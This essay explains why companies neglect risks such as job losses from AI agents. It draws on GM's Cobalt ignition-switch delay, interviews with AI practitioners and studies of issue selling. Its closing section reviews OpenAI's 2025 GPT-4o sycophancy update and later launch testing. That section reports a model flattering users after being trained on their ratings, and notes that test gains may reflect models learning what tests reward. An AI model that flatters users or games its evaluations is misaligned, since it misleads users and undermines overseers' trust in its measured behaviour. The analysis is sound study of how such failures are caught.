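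Some of the IBM developers described this kind of postponement. One told Lee and colleagues that the risk of an agent exploiting its users' trust was "much longer along the road map, not right now". Another said the team had "prioritized other functionalities first". Others put off safeguards because products or models were changing faster than they could evaluate and add them. Teams that wait for those changes to slow down may never add the safeguards.

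"Not right now" can also be a polite way of saying no. Old planning documents can help distinguish the two, because they show what else the team postponed at the same time. If the features it put off in March were finished by September, but the work on job losses has been moved to the next quarter four times in a row, the team has probably ranked that work last rather than taking its goals in turn. If a team does alternate between goals, its records should show bursts of work on the neglected one, perhaps after each launch.

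### The wrong label at General Motors

When a company has conflicting goals, people often use a problem's label to decide which goal applies. The best-documented case involves a car part.

In 2004 General Motors (GM) began selling the Chevrolet Cobalt, a small car whose ignition key turned too easily. A bump from the driver's knee, or a heavy key ring, could switch off the engine while the car was moving. The driver then lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM did not recall the car until 2014. Its board then hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long.

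Engineers at GM knew about the stalls from the beginning but treated them as a matter of customer convenience. They did not consider them a safety issue, Valukas (2014) told the US Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, and those who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key disabled the airbags. GM opened a tracking report on the problem in October 2004 and closed it without action, under a code meaning the part met requirements, according to company slides published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014). Valukas found, however, that the switch was far below GM's own specification.

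The label mattered because cost counted for problems labeled as inconveniences and not for those labeled as safety issues. Jennings and Trautman (2016), in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, quote his report at length. Employees told his investigators both that "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant" and that "cost is everything". The training material he found for GM's safety reviews did not mention weighing costs against benefits. A problem labeled an inconvenience went to committees that considered changes to cars in production, where engineers debated whether each remedy was worth the money. They decided that none was "an acceptable business case", a phrase a member of Congress quoted at an April 2014 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives.

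One of these committees was supposed to catch this sort of error. Valukas (2014) explains in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that GM included engineers from different vehicle systems so that somebody would recognize when a fault in one part affected another. The presentation the committee received on March 1, 2005 offered two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM had already told its dealers to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. Having the right experts on the committee does not seem to have helped much once they had been told what kind of problem they were looking at.

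MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas's conclusion that the label also made a repair seem less urgent. But the label may have come from the pressure to save money. An early draft of a bulletin to dealers said that the cars could "stall", and the version GM sent in December 2005 left the word out. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) quotes Valukas's explanation that "stall" was a "hot" word at GM because it might suggest that the car should be recalled. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that he had omitted documents in which GM's top managers treated stalling as a safety defect. If they did treat it that way, it is harder to excuse the label as ignorance.

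Valukas did not rule out the influence of cost. Jennings and Trautman go further and suggest that pressure made engineers play down the danger without meaning to. This is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence of what these engineers were thinking. Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents, so his account of who knew what and when is probably about as good as such accounts get. People's reasons for thinking as they did are harder to establish ten years later, particularly in an inquiry the company commissioned while facing lawsuits.

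The label also can't explain the whole delay. By 2007 people at GM were noticing that airbags were failing in Cobalts, which was clearly a safety problem, and by 2011 outside lawyers had warned the company that it might owe punitive damages. The investigation still made little progress. One reason was that the engineer responsible for the switch had quietly strengthened it in 2006 and kept the old part number, so two different switches looked like one in the records. An expert working for a victim's family found the difference in 2013 by taking two switches apart. GM then took another ten months to recall the car.

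Suppose the refund agent closes a complaint whenever a customer doesn't reply within an hour. The team files this under "user experience", and the product manager ranks it by its effect on satisfaction scores. Customers who gave up never fill in the survey, so the effect looks small. But some of them were legally owed a refund. If the team had filed the same tickets under "refund wrongly denied", they would have gone to a lawyer.

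An auditor who suspects a wrong label should search the tracker for words that describe what happened, such as "closed" or "no reply", instead of the name of the risk. The auditor can also write a neutral description of the facts and ask a few colleagues from other teams where they would file it. If most of them choose a stricter category than the team did, the label is probably part of the problem. Earlier drafts can then indicate whether the team misunderstood the harm or somebody softened the wording.

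### Nobody's job

Many people at GM dealt with the switch, but none of them had to decide what to do about it. The issue went through "an astonishing number of committees", Valukas wrote in a passage quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), and he found it nearly impossible to identify anyone who had made a decision. MPR News describes the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. Taking charge could also be expensive, because staff who wanted a change that affected other vehicles became responsible for the cost in those vehicles too, according to the parts of the report that Jennings and Trautman reproduce.

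Agent teams have a similar difficulty because they assemble products from parts that other people built. One IBM developer's agent relied on another team's tool, which had a security weakness. Fixing it was "not a priority for them", the developer told Lee and colleagues, so the agent team had to work around it. A second developer, whose product combined agents from several teams, found it hard to say who was responsible when an action failed.

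In cases like these, a senior manager could decide which team is responsible, since all the teams belong to one company. Responsibility for job losses is harder to assign. One company trains the model, another builds the refund agent, a retailer installs it, and an outsourcing firm employs the forty people whose contracts lapse. Each causes only part of the harm, and each can say, perhaps correctly, that another is better placed to act.

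A simple way to check whether a harm has an owner is to ask several people, separately, to name the person who could decide to act on it. If they give different names, or name a department, the harm probably has no owner. One IBM developer answered a similar question with "the organization". Unlike a harm of the wrong scale, a harm without an owner is often easy for people to describe, but they describe it as somebody else's responsibility.

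Even the explanation that a risk crosses boundaries between teams and companies can be an excuse. Data leaks cross them too, so they make a good comparison. If a leak involving three teams gets an owner by the afternoon, the boundaries were not much of an obstacle, and the auditor should ask why people worked across them for the leak but not for the other risk.

### When the harm costs the company nothing

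The likely answer is that leaks cost the company money, which brings back the rival explanation, that teams neglect job losses because working on them does not pay. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and they would expect a company to neglect it however good its meetings were. (Whether companies ought to deal with such harms at all is a separate question.)

A toy formula makes it easier to see how this explanation differs from the one based on attention:

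**priority = chance that somebody raises the risk × loss the firm itself would avoid ÷ days of work**

Priority is measured in dollars of expected loss prevented per day of work. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that wrong tool calls will cost the company $400,000 over the coming year. The expected loss is 0.3 × $400,000, or $120,000. If 20 days of work would prevent it, the priority is $120,000 ÷ 20, or $6,000 a day. The chance that somebody raises the risk is separate from the 0.3 chance of failure, and is close to 1 here because wrong tool calls come up every morning.

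Now suppose that the agent's effect on employment costs society $5 million, of which the company bears 0.1%, perhaps through bad publicity. The company would save $5,000 by doing 60 days of work. Even if somebody always raises the risk, the company saves about $83 per day of work. These figures are all invented, and the table varies them.

| Case | Chance somebody raises it | Loss the firm would avoid | Days | Priority per day |
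|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool calls | 1 | $120,000 | 20 | $6,000 |
| Job losses, firm bears 0.1%, never raised | 0 | $5,000 | 60 | $0 |
| Job losses, firm bears 0.1%, always raised | 1 | $5,000 | 60 | $83 |
| Job losses, firm bears 7.2%, never raised | 0 | $360,000 | 60 | $0 |
| Job losses, firm bears 7.2%, always raised | 1 | $360,000 | 60 | $6,000 |
| Job losses, firm bears nothing, always raised | 1 | $0 | 60 | $0 |

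The priority of job losses is zero if nobody ever raises them, even if the company bears the full $5 million cost, and it is also zero if the company bears none of the cost, however often they are raised. If the company bears 0.1% of the social cost, putting job losses on every agenda increases their priority from zero to $83, only a little more than 1% of the priority of wrong tool calls. The company would have to bear 7.2% of the social cost for the two priorities to be equal.

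Someone who can't change the company's share of the cost can still look for a quicker measure. If two days spent preparing retraining advice for clients avoided a tenth of the company's $5,000 loss, the priority would be $250 a day. That is three times the priority of the 60-day project but still far below that of the refund errors.

Multiplying the formula's first two terms builds in part of its conclusion, that neither term is enough alone. In practice the two terms also affect each other. A company that stands to lose $360,000 will probably pay someone to raise the subject, and an employee who keeps raising it may create a loss by making the company's neglect embarrassing. People also act on motives that have no dollar value.

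Another problem is that a loss to a company may not be a loss to the people who make its decisions. GM estimated in its slides that replacing the switches would cost $37.7 million. In 2015 the company paid $900 million to settle the criminal case, and by then more than 100 deaths had been attributed to the defect. The estimate covered fewer cars than GM eventually recalled, so the comparison is rough, but GM as a whole would clearly have gained from an early repair. The engineers who rejected it were accountable for the cost of the car, not for the cost of lawsuits ten years later.

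### Telling the two explanations apart

Finding out that developers know about job losses does little to explain why the risk is left aside. Lee and colleagues think their interviewees may well have known about societal harms they did not bring up. Someone can know about a harm but never mention it to anyone with the power to act, either because there is no suitable occasion or because there is nothing to gain. The person stays silent in both cases, so we can't tell from the silence alone which reason applies.

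The auditor can learn more from what happened the last time somebody raised the harm, with enough facts, to a person who could have acted. If that person understood it but declined because a client would object, incentives are the better explanation. The company's structure is the better explanation if the person agreed but the matter was then dropped because it didn't fit any form or budget. The auditor should look for notes from the time, since people asked later may give a respectable reason instead of the real one.

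Risks are also informative when the two explanations make opposite predictions about them. If attention matters independently, we should find some risks that would cost the company a lot but that nobody works on because nobody raises them. GM's early handling of the switch looks like an example, if the engineers really did not know about the airbags. Members of Congress were not sure of that. At the June 2014 hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Diana DeGette complained that Valukas had not fully explained why GM did not consider stalling a safety issue. The opposite case would be a harm that costs the company almost nothing but gets serious work as soon as it appears on an agenda. A few clear examples would be hard to explain by money alone.

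Adding a question about employment to some teams' launch forms would test only the effect of attention. A better test would also charge half the teams in each group, from their own budgets, for jobs lost at their clients. If attention is what's missing, the question should increase work on job losses even without the charge, and if incentives are what's missing, the charge should increase it even without the question. If the toy formula is right, only the teams with both should change much. The charge would have to be one that teams didn't discuss every week, because otherwise it would also draw their attention to job losses. Arguments over who caused each lost job would also be hard to avoid.

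The nearest existing experiment is on individual programmers. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers each build an algorithm to predict people's scores on a mathematics test, and randomly varied the engineers' incentives, awareness of AI ethics, technical knowledge and training data. The conference version, *Biased Programmers or Biased Data* (2020), lists reminders about bias among the measures under study. With this design, researchers can vary reminders and rewards separately and measure the effect on what engineers build, which is better than asking the engineers afterwards.

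The experiment bears only indirectly on the dispute about agent teams. Each engineer worked on a task that someone else had set, so nobody had to persuade a product manager to accept work on a risk or find out which team was responsible for it. Programmers can also fix bias in their own programs' predictions, but they mostly can't fix job losses at a client. No published experiment seems to have varied both channels and incentives among teams that build AI agents, so for now choosing between the two explanations depends on evidence from inside each company.

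## Raising a neglected risk from inside the company

Sometimes a company isn't working on job losses only because nobody has made the case to anyone with the authority to approve the work. An employee can make that case, which in the toy formula increases the chance that somebody raises the risk. A good argument may also correct managers' estimates of what the company stands to lose, but it can't make the company bear losses that fall on other people.

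In Dutton and Ashford's 1993 model of issue selling, an employee who wants to raise an issue makes a series of choices. They weigh the chance of success against the possible damage to their standing. They then package the issue by deciding what kind of problem to call it, what evidence to show and whether to tie it to other issues. They also choose whom to involve, whether to raise it publicly or privately, and whether to use formal channels or conversation.

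### Deciding whether to speak

Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997), in *Reading the wind*, asked middle managers how they judge whether to raise an issue. The managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture as good signs. Bad signs included fear of negative consequences, uncertainty and downsizing, so it may be hard to raise risks to other people's jobs at a company that is cutting its own staff. In a second study, managers thought they would damage their image most by breaking the company's norms for raising issues, by leaving themselves politically exposed, or by approaching top managers they hardly knew. The two studies don't show how accurate these judgments were, and a manager who stays silent never finds out whether it would have been safe to speak.

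Much of what we know about how raising a risk affects employees at technology companies predates today's AI agents. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on AI ethics at such companies. The interviewees' colleagues were usually friendly, but the companies judged staff by launches and product metrics, so anyone who slowed a launch over an ethical problem took a risk with their career. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches, with nothing to protect him if they objected. Several interviewees thought people from marginalized backgrounds faced the greatest risks.

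The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews may therefore leave out the people who suffered most for speaking up, and those who had no complaints.

*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) reports similar difficulties from 16 practitioners at 13 companies. Some described burnout, and one mentioned colleagues who had "spent a lot of social capital" on this work. Another said that a company often has only one responsible-AI team, so a member who falls out with the team's manager has nowhere to transfer. An engineer on an agent team can move to another product, but may have more trouble explaining why call-centre jobs are an engineer's concern.

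Newer evidence about AI labs mostly concerns the commitments in their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates safety frameworks, the policies in which labs tie measured model capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a suspected violation through the company's "Raising Concerns Policy" and commits the company to investigating. It still scored only 25% for speak-up culture, because it doesn't guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. The rating covers the framework's text, and the separate policy may offer more protection. The channel is for violations of the framework, so an engineer worried about 400 call-centre jobs has no violation to report. Researchers do not appear to have tracked what happened to lab employees who raised concerns, or to the concerns themselves.

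Before raising a risk, an employee can find out what happened to the last person who raised a similar one. If that person has left the company and nobody will say why, it makes sense to find allies first. Legal protections for whistleblowers may not cover a harm that breaks no law.

### What sellers remember doing

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* summarizes a 2001 study in which 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital gave 82 accounts of trying to get top managers' attention, including both successes and failures. The managers packaged issues, for example by writing them up as business plans or connecting them to other goals. They also involved peers and superiors, used formal channels, read up on the issues beforehand and chose when to raise them. To do this well, they had to know who mattered, how people in the hospital usually did things, and what its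 leaders wanted to achieve.

Asking about failures makes the study more useful than a collection of success stories. But the managers explained their own results from memory, and people tend to credit success to skill and blame failure on circumstances. The study also defined an issue as something that could affect the hospital's performance, so the issues it covers are more like refund errors than unemployment.

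Later interviews have a stronger bias towards success. *The Construction of A Strategic Issue* (Vacquier, Garreau and Dameron, 2024) draws on interviews with 42 middle managers from several industries. Fourteen of them worked for food or car companies, and 13 of those 14 described a successful attempt. Attempts are unlikely to succeed that often, so these managers probably chose to talk about their successes. The study also relies on the managers' own accounts of how decision-makers reacted.

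The closest precedent for raising a diffuse societal harm is Howard-Grenville's *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* (2007), which follows employees at a high-tech manufacturer who tried to bring environmental considerations into the design of new manufacturing processes. The study draws on six years of observation, company records and interviews, so it depends less on people's memories. The employees' moves changed considerably as they accumulated assets and learned from earlier attempts. Howard-Grenville concluded that a move gets attention when it draws on a schema the listeners already hold, meaning an established way of understanding the work. Engineers on an agent team, for example, might respond more readily to a failing test than to a report on the labor market.

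On this evidence, one failed attempt doesn't show that nobody will ever take up an issue. But six years is a long time in an AI company. An intern told Ali and colleagues about having three bosses in three months, and others complained that frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they depended on. A group that has to start again after each reorganization will learn much more slowly than the group Howard-Grenville studied.

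### Threat or opportunity

Dutton and Jackson argued in 1987 that managers respond to an issue partly according to whether they label it a threat or an opportunity. Managers see a threat when the situation looks negative, a loss seems likely and they have little control, and an opportunity when it looks positive and controllable and a gain seems likely. Dutton and Jackson predicted that managers who labeled an issue a threat would make larger changes inside the organization, while those who labeled it an opportunity would involve more people in the decision and take smaller steps, directed more outside the organization. In a 1988 follow-up, they found that managers were more sensitive to signs of threat than to signs of opportunity.

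Responsible-AI staff seem to rely heavily on threats to the company when they make their case. All 16 practitioners whom Wang and colleagues interviewed mentioned fear of bad press, and six found it useful to keep a list of other companies' public failures. But fear may also make managers avoid scrutiny. One practitioner's company was working on responsible AI but was too afraid of criticism to discuss it publicly or do anything visible. Similarly, if an engineer warns that journalists will blame the refund agent for layoffs, managers could respond with a communications plan and do nothing for the call-centre workers.

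Several interviewees instead presented responsible AI as an opportunity for the company to stand out from competitors. One said this suited companies that could not match larger rivals in generative AI. But another said that nobody agrees on how much responsibility is enough, so a company can advertise it without doing much. For job losses, the opportunity might be a paid service that helps clients retrain staff. Unlike a warning, this gives people something to build, but it works only if clients are willing to pay for it.

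### The business case and the moral case

Employees who raise a neglected risk must decide whether to argue from the company's interests or from what is right. Most seem to choose the company's interests. In slides from a talk, Mayer (2016) cites research from 1989 and 2006 in which managers and employees tended to avoid moral language when trying to influence others at work. One ethics worker in the study by Ali and colleagues rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

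This habit may be a mistake. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) concluded from three field surveys and an experiment that moral language persuades managers best, especially when the employee ties it to the organization's values or mission. Moral language appeared to work because managers expected to feel guilty if they did nothing. The study did not find that it worked by making them want to do good.

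Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* describes a survey of 141 working adults, almost half of whom had raised social issues with management. Another survey matched 88 employees with their managers. The employees reported how they had argued, and the managers rated how persuasive they had been. Moral language that fitted the company's mission was associated with more support from managers than economic language or moral language alone. Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which is easier to sell to managers at a water utility than at a paper mill.

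In the experiment that Michigan Ross describes, the economic argument did better than the moral one, contrary to the surveys. The researchers asked 170 adults to imagine supervising an employee who suggested a green technology. Mayer suggested that participants may have answered according to how they thought managers ought to decide. That may be right, but the surveys have a problem that the experiment avoids by having researchers choose the argument. Employees in the surveys chose their own, and they may have saved moral language for managers they already expected to agree. Despite the contrary result, Mayer and colleagues count an experiment among their supporting evidence. They may mean a different one, or a comparison that takes the company's values into account.

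The effect also looks modest. The axis on Mayer's chart runs from 5 to 6, so the best approach beat the worst by less than one point. Employees in the first survey raised issues ranging from local charity to disaster relief, which rarely threaten what a company sells. But with AI agents, the harm can be part of what the client is paying for, since most of the builders surveyed by Pan and colleagues wanted to reduce human work.

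A manager must also feel responsible before guilt can have any effect. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a study of people who work on AI agents, found that many approached ethical questions through law, company policy or business practice. Some regarded AI tools as neutral and left responsibility with the user. One product manager said customers were often "just closer to the decision-making process". A manager who thinks this way is unlikely to feel guilty about a client's staffing decisions, whatever the company's mission statement says.

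The interviews with AI practitioners can't show whether a moral or a business case works better, because people who seldom make moral arguments have little experience of how well they work. One practitioner interviewed by Wang and colleagues did appeal to colleagues' morals and found that it often succeeded. The evidence seems good enough to justify trying a moral argument when one of the company's stated values clearly covers the people harmed, but it is too weak to justify dropping the business case.

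### How a business case can shrink the work

A successful business case may still change what the company agrees to do. In many of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners thought profit arguments were more likely to produce surface compliance than real change. A 2024 study in the review describes companies adopting ethical practices only where these suited their business incentives.

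In one case reported by Wang and colleagues, a practitioner wanted a team to make its system more explainable and transparent. The team wanted to collect as much data as possible, so the practitioner argued that people would talk more to a system they understood, "and that means more data for us". This argument gives the team more reason to explain its system, but also to collect personal data, which may be the larger risk.

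Job losses are also harder to present as a fault in the product. Ethics workers can often do this with bias, because a biased system gives some customers worse results, but a refund agent that replaces forty people may be working perfectly. The same practitioner told Wang and colleagues that teams readily accepted privacy assessments and bias tests, but that things got "a little murkier" with subjects such as labor impacts.

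Sometimes there is no honest business case. BSR's *When the Business Case and Shared Value Aren't Enough* gives the example of a living wage, which can raise a company's costs without a financial benefit it can prove. If the company bears 0.1% of the cost of job losses, as in the earlier example, an employee who promises large savings is exaggerating, and a manager who checks the figures may not believe the employee's next warning.

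### One concern in three memos

Suppose an engineer on the refund agent's team wants to do something about the 400 posts a year that its 50 clients leave unfilled. The engineer could write to the product manager in moral terms (the details of all three memos are invented):

> We say our products make working life better. Last year our clients left about 400 call-centre posts unfilled because of the refund agent, and one client is about to let 40 contracts lapse. We have never asked what happens to the people affected. I think we owe them fair warning. Could we ask new clients to tell their staff about the agent three months before it goes live?

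The engineer actually believes this argument, which covers every client and will still hold if the agent improves. The engineer also follows the best-supported advice from Mayer and colleagues by linking the request to something the company says about itself. But the product manager has no budget for fair warning and may regard staffing as the clients' business, and colleagues who built the agent may feel accused.

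The engineer could write about losing clients instead:

> Four clients cut their support staff within a month of installing the refund agent. Two of them now have week-long backlogs of cases the agent can't handle, and they blame us. Together they pay us $600,000 a year. I suggest we advise new clients to keep their experienced staff for the first six months.

The product manager can now compare a sum of money with other work, and the account managers have a reason to help. Deng and colleagues distinguish this kind of argument, based on what particular customers want now, from promises of long-term profit. In several of the studies they reviewed, teams became more willing to invest once customers showed concrete interest.

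But the memo protects far fewer people. If only five of the 50 clients are likely to have backlogs, and each leaves eight posts unfilled a year, the advice concerns 40 of the 400 jobs. It applies only to staff the clients still need, and only for six months. If the engineers then teach the agent to handle the difficult cases, the argument for keeping people no longer holds.

The last version is for the company's lawyers:

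> Our sales slides promise clients a 20% cut in support staff within a year. Some clients operate in countries where employers must consult workers before large layoffs. If a client skips that step to meet our timetable, we could be drawn into any dispute that follows. Could you please check the slides and the rollout guide before the next launch?

Unlike the engineer, a lawyer can hold up a launch. Nearly all the practitioners Wang and colleagues interviewed mentioned legal compliance as a reason to invest in responsible AI, and one said that even a weak lawsuit worries companies because of what might come out. But the duty to consult normally falls on the client, as the employer, so the lawyer may decide that the company doesn't have to act. And posts that clients leave empty when people quit may not count as layoffs. The easiest response would be to delete the 20% from the slides, much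 as GM removed "stall" from its bulletin to dealers, but clients would go on cutting staff at the same rate.

The three memos ask for different things, and the requests became easier to grant as they moved away from the original worry. It may help the engineer to decide what to ask for before choosing how to argue for it. If the aim is to give workers three months' warning, the engineer can ask for that in every version and argue to the product manager that warned staff are more likely to stay and deal with the backlog. If no business argument supports the request, it is better to find that out before sending a memo that asks for something else.

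### Allies, forum and timing

The product manager should probably hear about the risk before getting the memo. Vacquier and colleagues found that managers usually worked out their case in informal talks with people they knew well before presenting it formally. In those talks they learned whose interests they could connect to the issue and which examples people remembered. An account manager who has heard a client's complaints would be a good person for the engineer to start with.

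Allies also need influence. An ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that he asked around to learn whose opinion mattered in a team, then made sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Outsiders can help too. One practitioner told Wang and colleagues that managers sometimes accept from a consultant what they would not accept from their own staff.

Product managers are a natural audience because they control a team's time. Ali and colleagues report that ethics workers had better experiences when they talked to teams while a product was still an idea. Close to launch, even sympathetic teams said they had no time. The engineer will do better to raise the three months' warning while the team is planning the next version. Some practitioners attached their requests to changes that were coming anyway, and one used a move to new hardware as the occasion for a responsible-AI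 change.

If the product manager refuses, the engineer may want a more formal forum, but few companies seem to have a good one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government project to build highly capable AI, recommends copying the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where staff can submit a differing professional opinion to a panel and appeal its decision. A panel has to answer the objection, whereas a manager can ignore an email. The process suits technical disputes, such as whether a safety test is adequate. A panel of engineers would have less basis for deciding how much the company owes a client's former staff.

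### Asking for something people can do

People who accept an argument may still not know what to do next. When ethics workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues recommended software for checking fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. "Ask new clients to give three months' warning" is easier to act on than "consider the effect on employment", because somebody can put it in the rollout guide this week and check next quarter whether clients gave the warning.

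The request should also allow for the pride of whoever made the original decision. Ashford and Detert's *Get the Boss to Buy In* describes an engineering manager at an energy company who wanted to replace a gas-cleaning system his boss had chosen only a year earlier. He compared the two systems using data from similar plants, and mentioned that user reviews of the alternative had become available only in recent months, so the boss could change course without admitting a mistake. The refund agent's engineer could likewise say, truthfully, that nobody had added up the 400 posts until now.

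Several practitioners told Wang and colleagues that coworkers were far more likely to adopt changes that took little effort. One described the responsible-AI team as a "steering wheel" and not a gate, and regretted that the team therefore couldn't make radical changes. The engineer faces the same compromise. A trial with two clients is easier to approve than a new rule for all 50, but with eight posts per client, it would reach about 16 of the 400 people. If the engineer asks for the trial, it makes sense to agree at the same meeting on what result would lead the team to extend it, since the product manager may have a different job by the time the trial ends.

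## Changing what information reaches a launch decision

If the product manager changes jobs, the engineer may have to make the same case again to the next one. If the papers for every launch meeting included a line about call-centre jobs, the concern would reach the meeting no matter who held either job. But decision-makers can hear a concern and still go ahead with a launch. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which is known as sycophancy. OpenAI knew that some of its own testers were uneasy about the update but launched it anyway, then withdrew it within days.

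GPT-4o in ChatGPT was a chatbot, not an AI agent, and a chatbot's flattery mainly harms its users. The case is still useful because OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the launch decision in unusual detail.

### How the update passed review

OpenAI makes such an update by testing many small changes to a model's training separately and then combining them. One change in April added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra training reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The new reward probably made sycophancy worse, because people sometimes give agreeable answers better ratings.

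Several channels could have brought the fault to light before launch.

| Channel | What it covered | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | OpenAI describes no power to block |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it | Not by rule |
| Safety tests for misuse | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Yes |
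| Tests for hallucination and deception | False or misleading answers | Not usually; staff used them to track progress |
| Tests for severe risks | Help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, for example | Apparently, but only for the most advanced models |
| User trials | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Not by rule, but good results decided this launch |
| Research on emotional reliance | Unhealthy dependence on the chatbot | No, because it was not part of the release process |

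The blocking tests were mostly about malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that flattered ordinary users. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Such a test was technically feasible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times report draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

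The results looked good in both the offline tests and the user trial, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small group and compared it with other versions. Four employees said that people in the trial preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The only evidence against launching was that some expert testers felt uneasy about the new version, and OpenAI decided to launch it.

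The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that the model "felt" slightly off to some testers, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If OpenAI is right, the testers had no agreed name for what they noticed, and a sycophancy score might have given their warning more weight. If the employees are right, the testers had named the problem but couldn't stop the launch. Each side had a reason to prefer its own version, since a clear warning makes the staff look better and OpenAI look worse.

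In a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers. This seems right, especially about the user trials. OpenAI had trained the model to earn good ratings from users, then judged it partly by user ratings. If people enjoy flattery, a better model and a more flattering one would both do well, so OpenAI couldn't tell from a good result which it had.

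OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users complained right away, and by Monday the company was restoring the previous version. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticized "the last couple of" updates in a post, which suggests that the earlier version was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the earlier version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. People at a launch meeting who compare each version only with the one before can easily miss a fault that has built up over several versions.

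### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception, hallucination and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its offline tests and user trials, and check more closely whether models follow its published guidelines.

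OpenAI said it would add an "alpha" phase to some launches, in which volunteers try a model early and send comments. Volunteers can use comments to explain what is wrong with an answer, which they can't do with a thumbs-up. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter first statement, OpenAI had already promised more ways for users to test models before release. The company also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

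OpenAI was quick to add the sycophancy tests. That August, it reported in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that one of its main new models scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early user trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the improvement on the offline test may partly reflect the model learning what the test rewards. A year later, the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, had sections on hallucinations, mental health and jailbreaks but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the tests, but the public can no longer compare the results from one card to the next.

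Emotional reliance was a known line of research, but it took longer to enter the launch process, at six months. In August 2025, OpenAI was still working out how to measure it. In October, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

Including emotional reliance tests in the launch process did not mean that a worse score would stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) gives results for deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance. The share of unacceptable answers rose from 1.4% with the previous model to 5.5% with GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI called this a slight regression, said it was investigating and released the model. The new model still did far better than the August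 version of GPT-5, which had failed 31% of the time.

The August 2026 update is a harder case. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's safety policies rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the update, noting that user trials had shown no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, had also cited reassuring trials to counter a drop in the emotional-reliance score, although that drop was not statistically significant.

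The newer trials are better evidence than the one in April 2025 because OpenAI now counts harmful answers in them as well as measuring whether people like the model. But a change in the rate of harmful answers is hard to detect when the conversations that lead to them are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. In a trial of 100,000 messages (an invented figure), about 50 would contain such signs. If the rate of bad answers to those messages tripled from 2% to 6%, the expected number would go from one to three, a difference that chance could easily produce. OpenAI may run much larger trials, but it acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 card that such measurements have wide error bars.

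OpenAI promised to consider behavior problems as possible reasons to block a launch, not to set a pass mark, so none of this proves that it broke its promise. Outsiders also see only the models that OpenAI released, and a version that it rejected or repaired would usually leave no public trace. In July 2025 a group of former US government technologists asked in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) who had authorized the April update and what results it had needed to pass. They also noted that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes. Later system cards include many more scores but don't make clear how low a score on emotional reliance would have to be to stop a launch.

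The clearest new power to block a model involves agents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to go through blocking alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI introduced these tests because of a security incident and the model's hacking ability, so the trouble with GPT-4o had little, if anything, to do with them.

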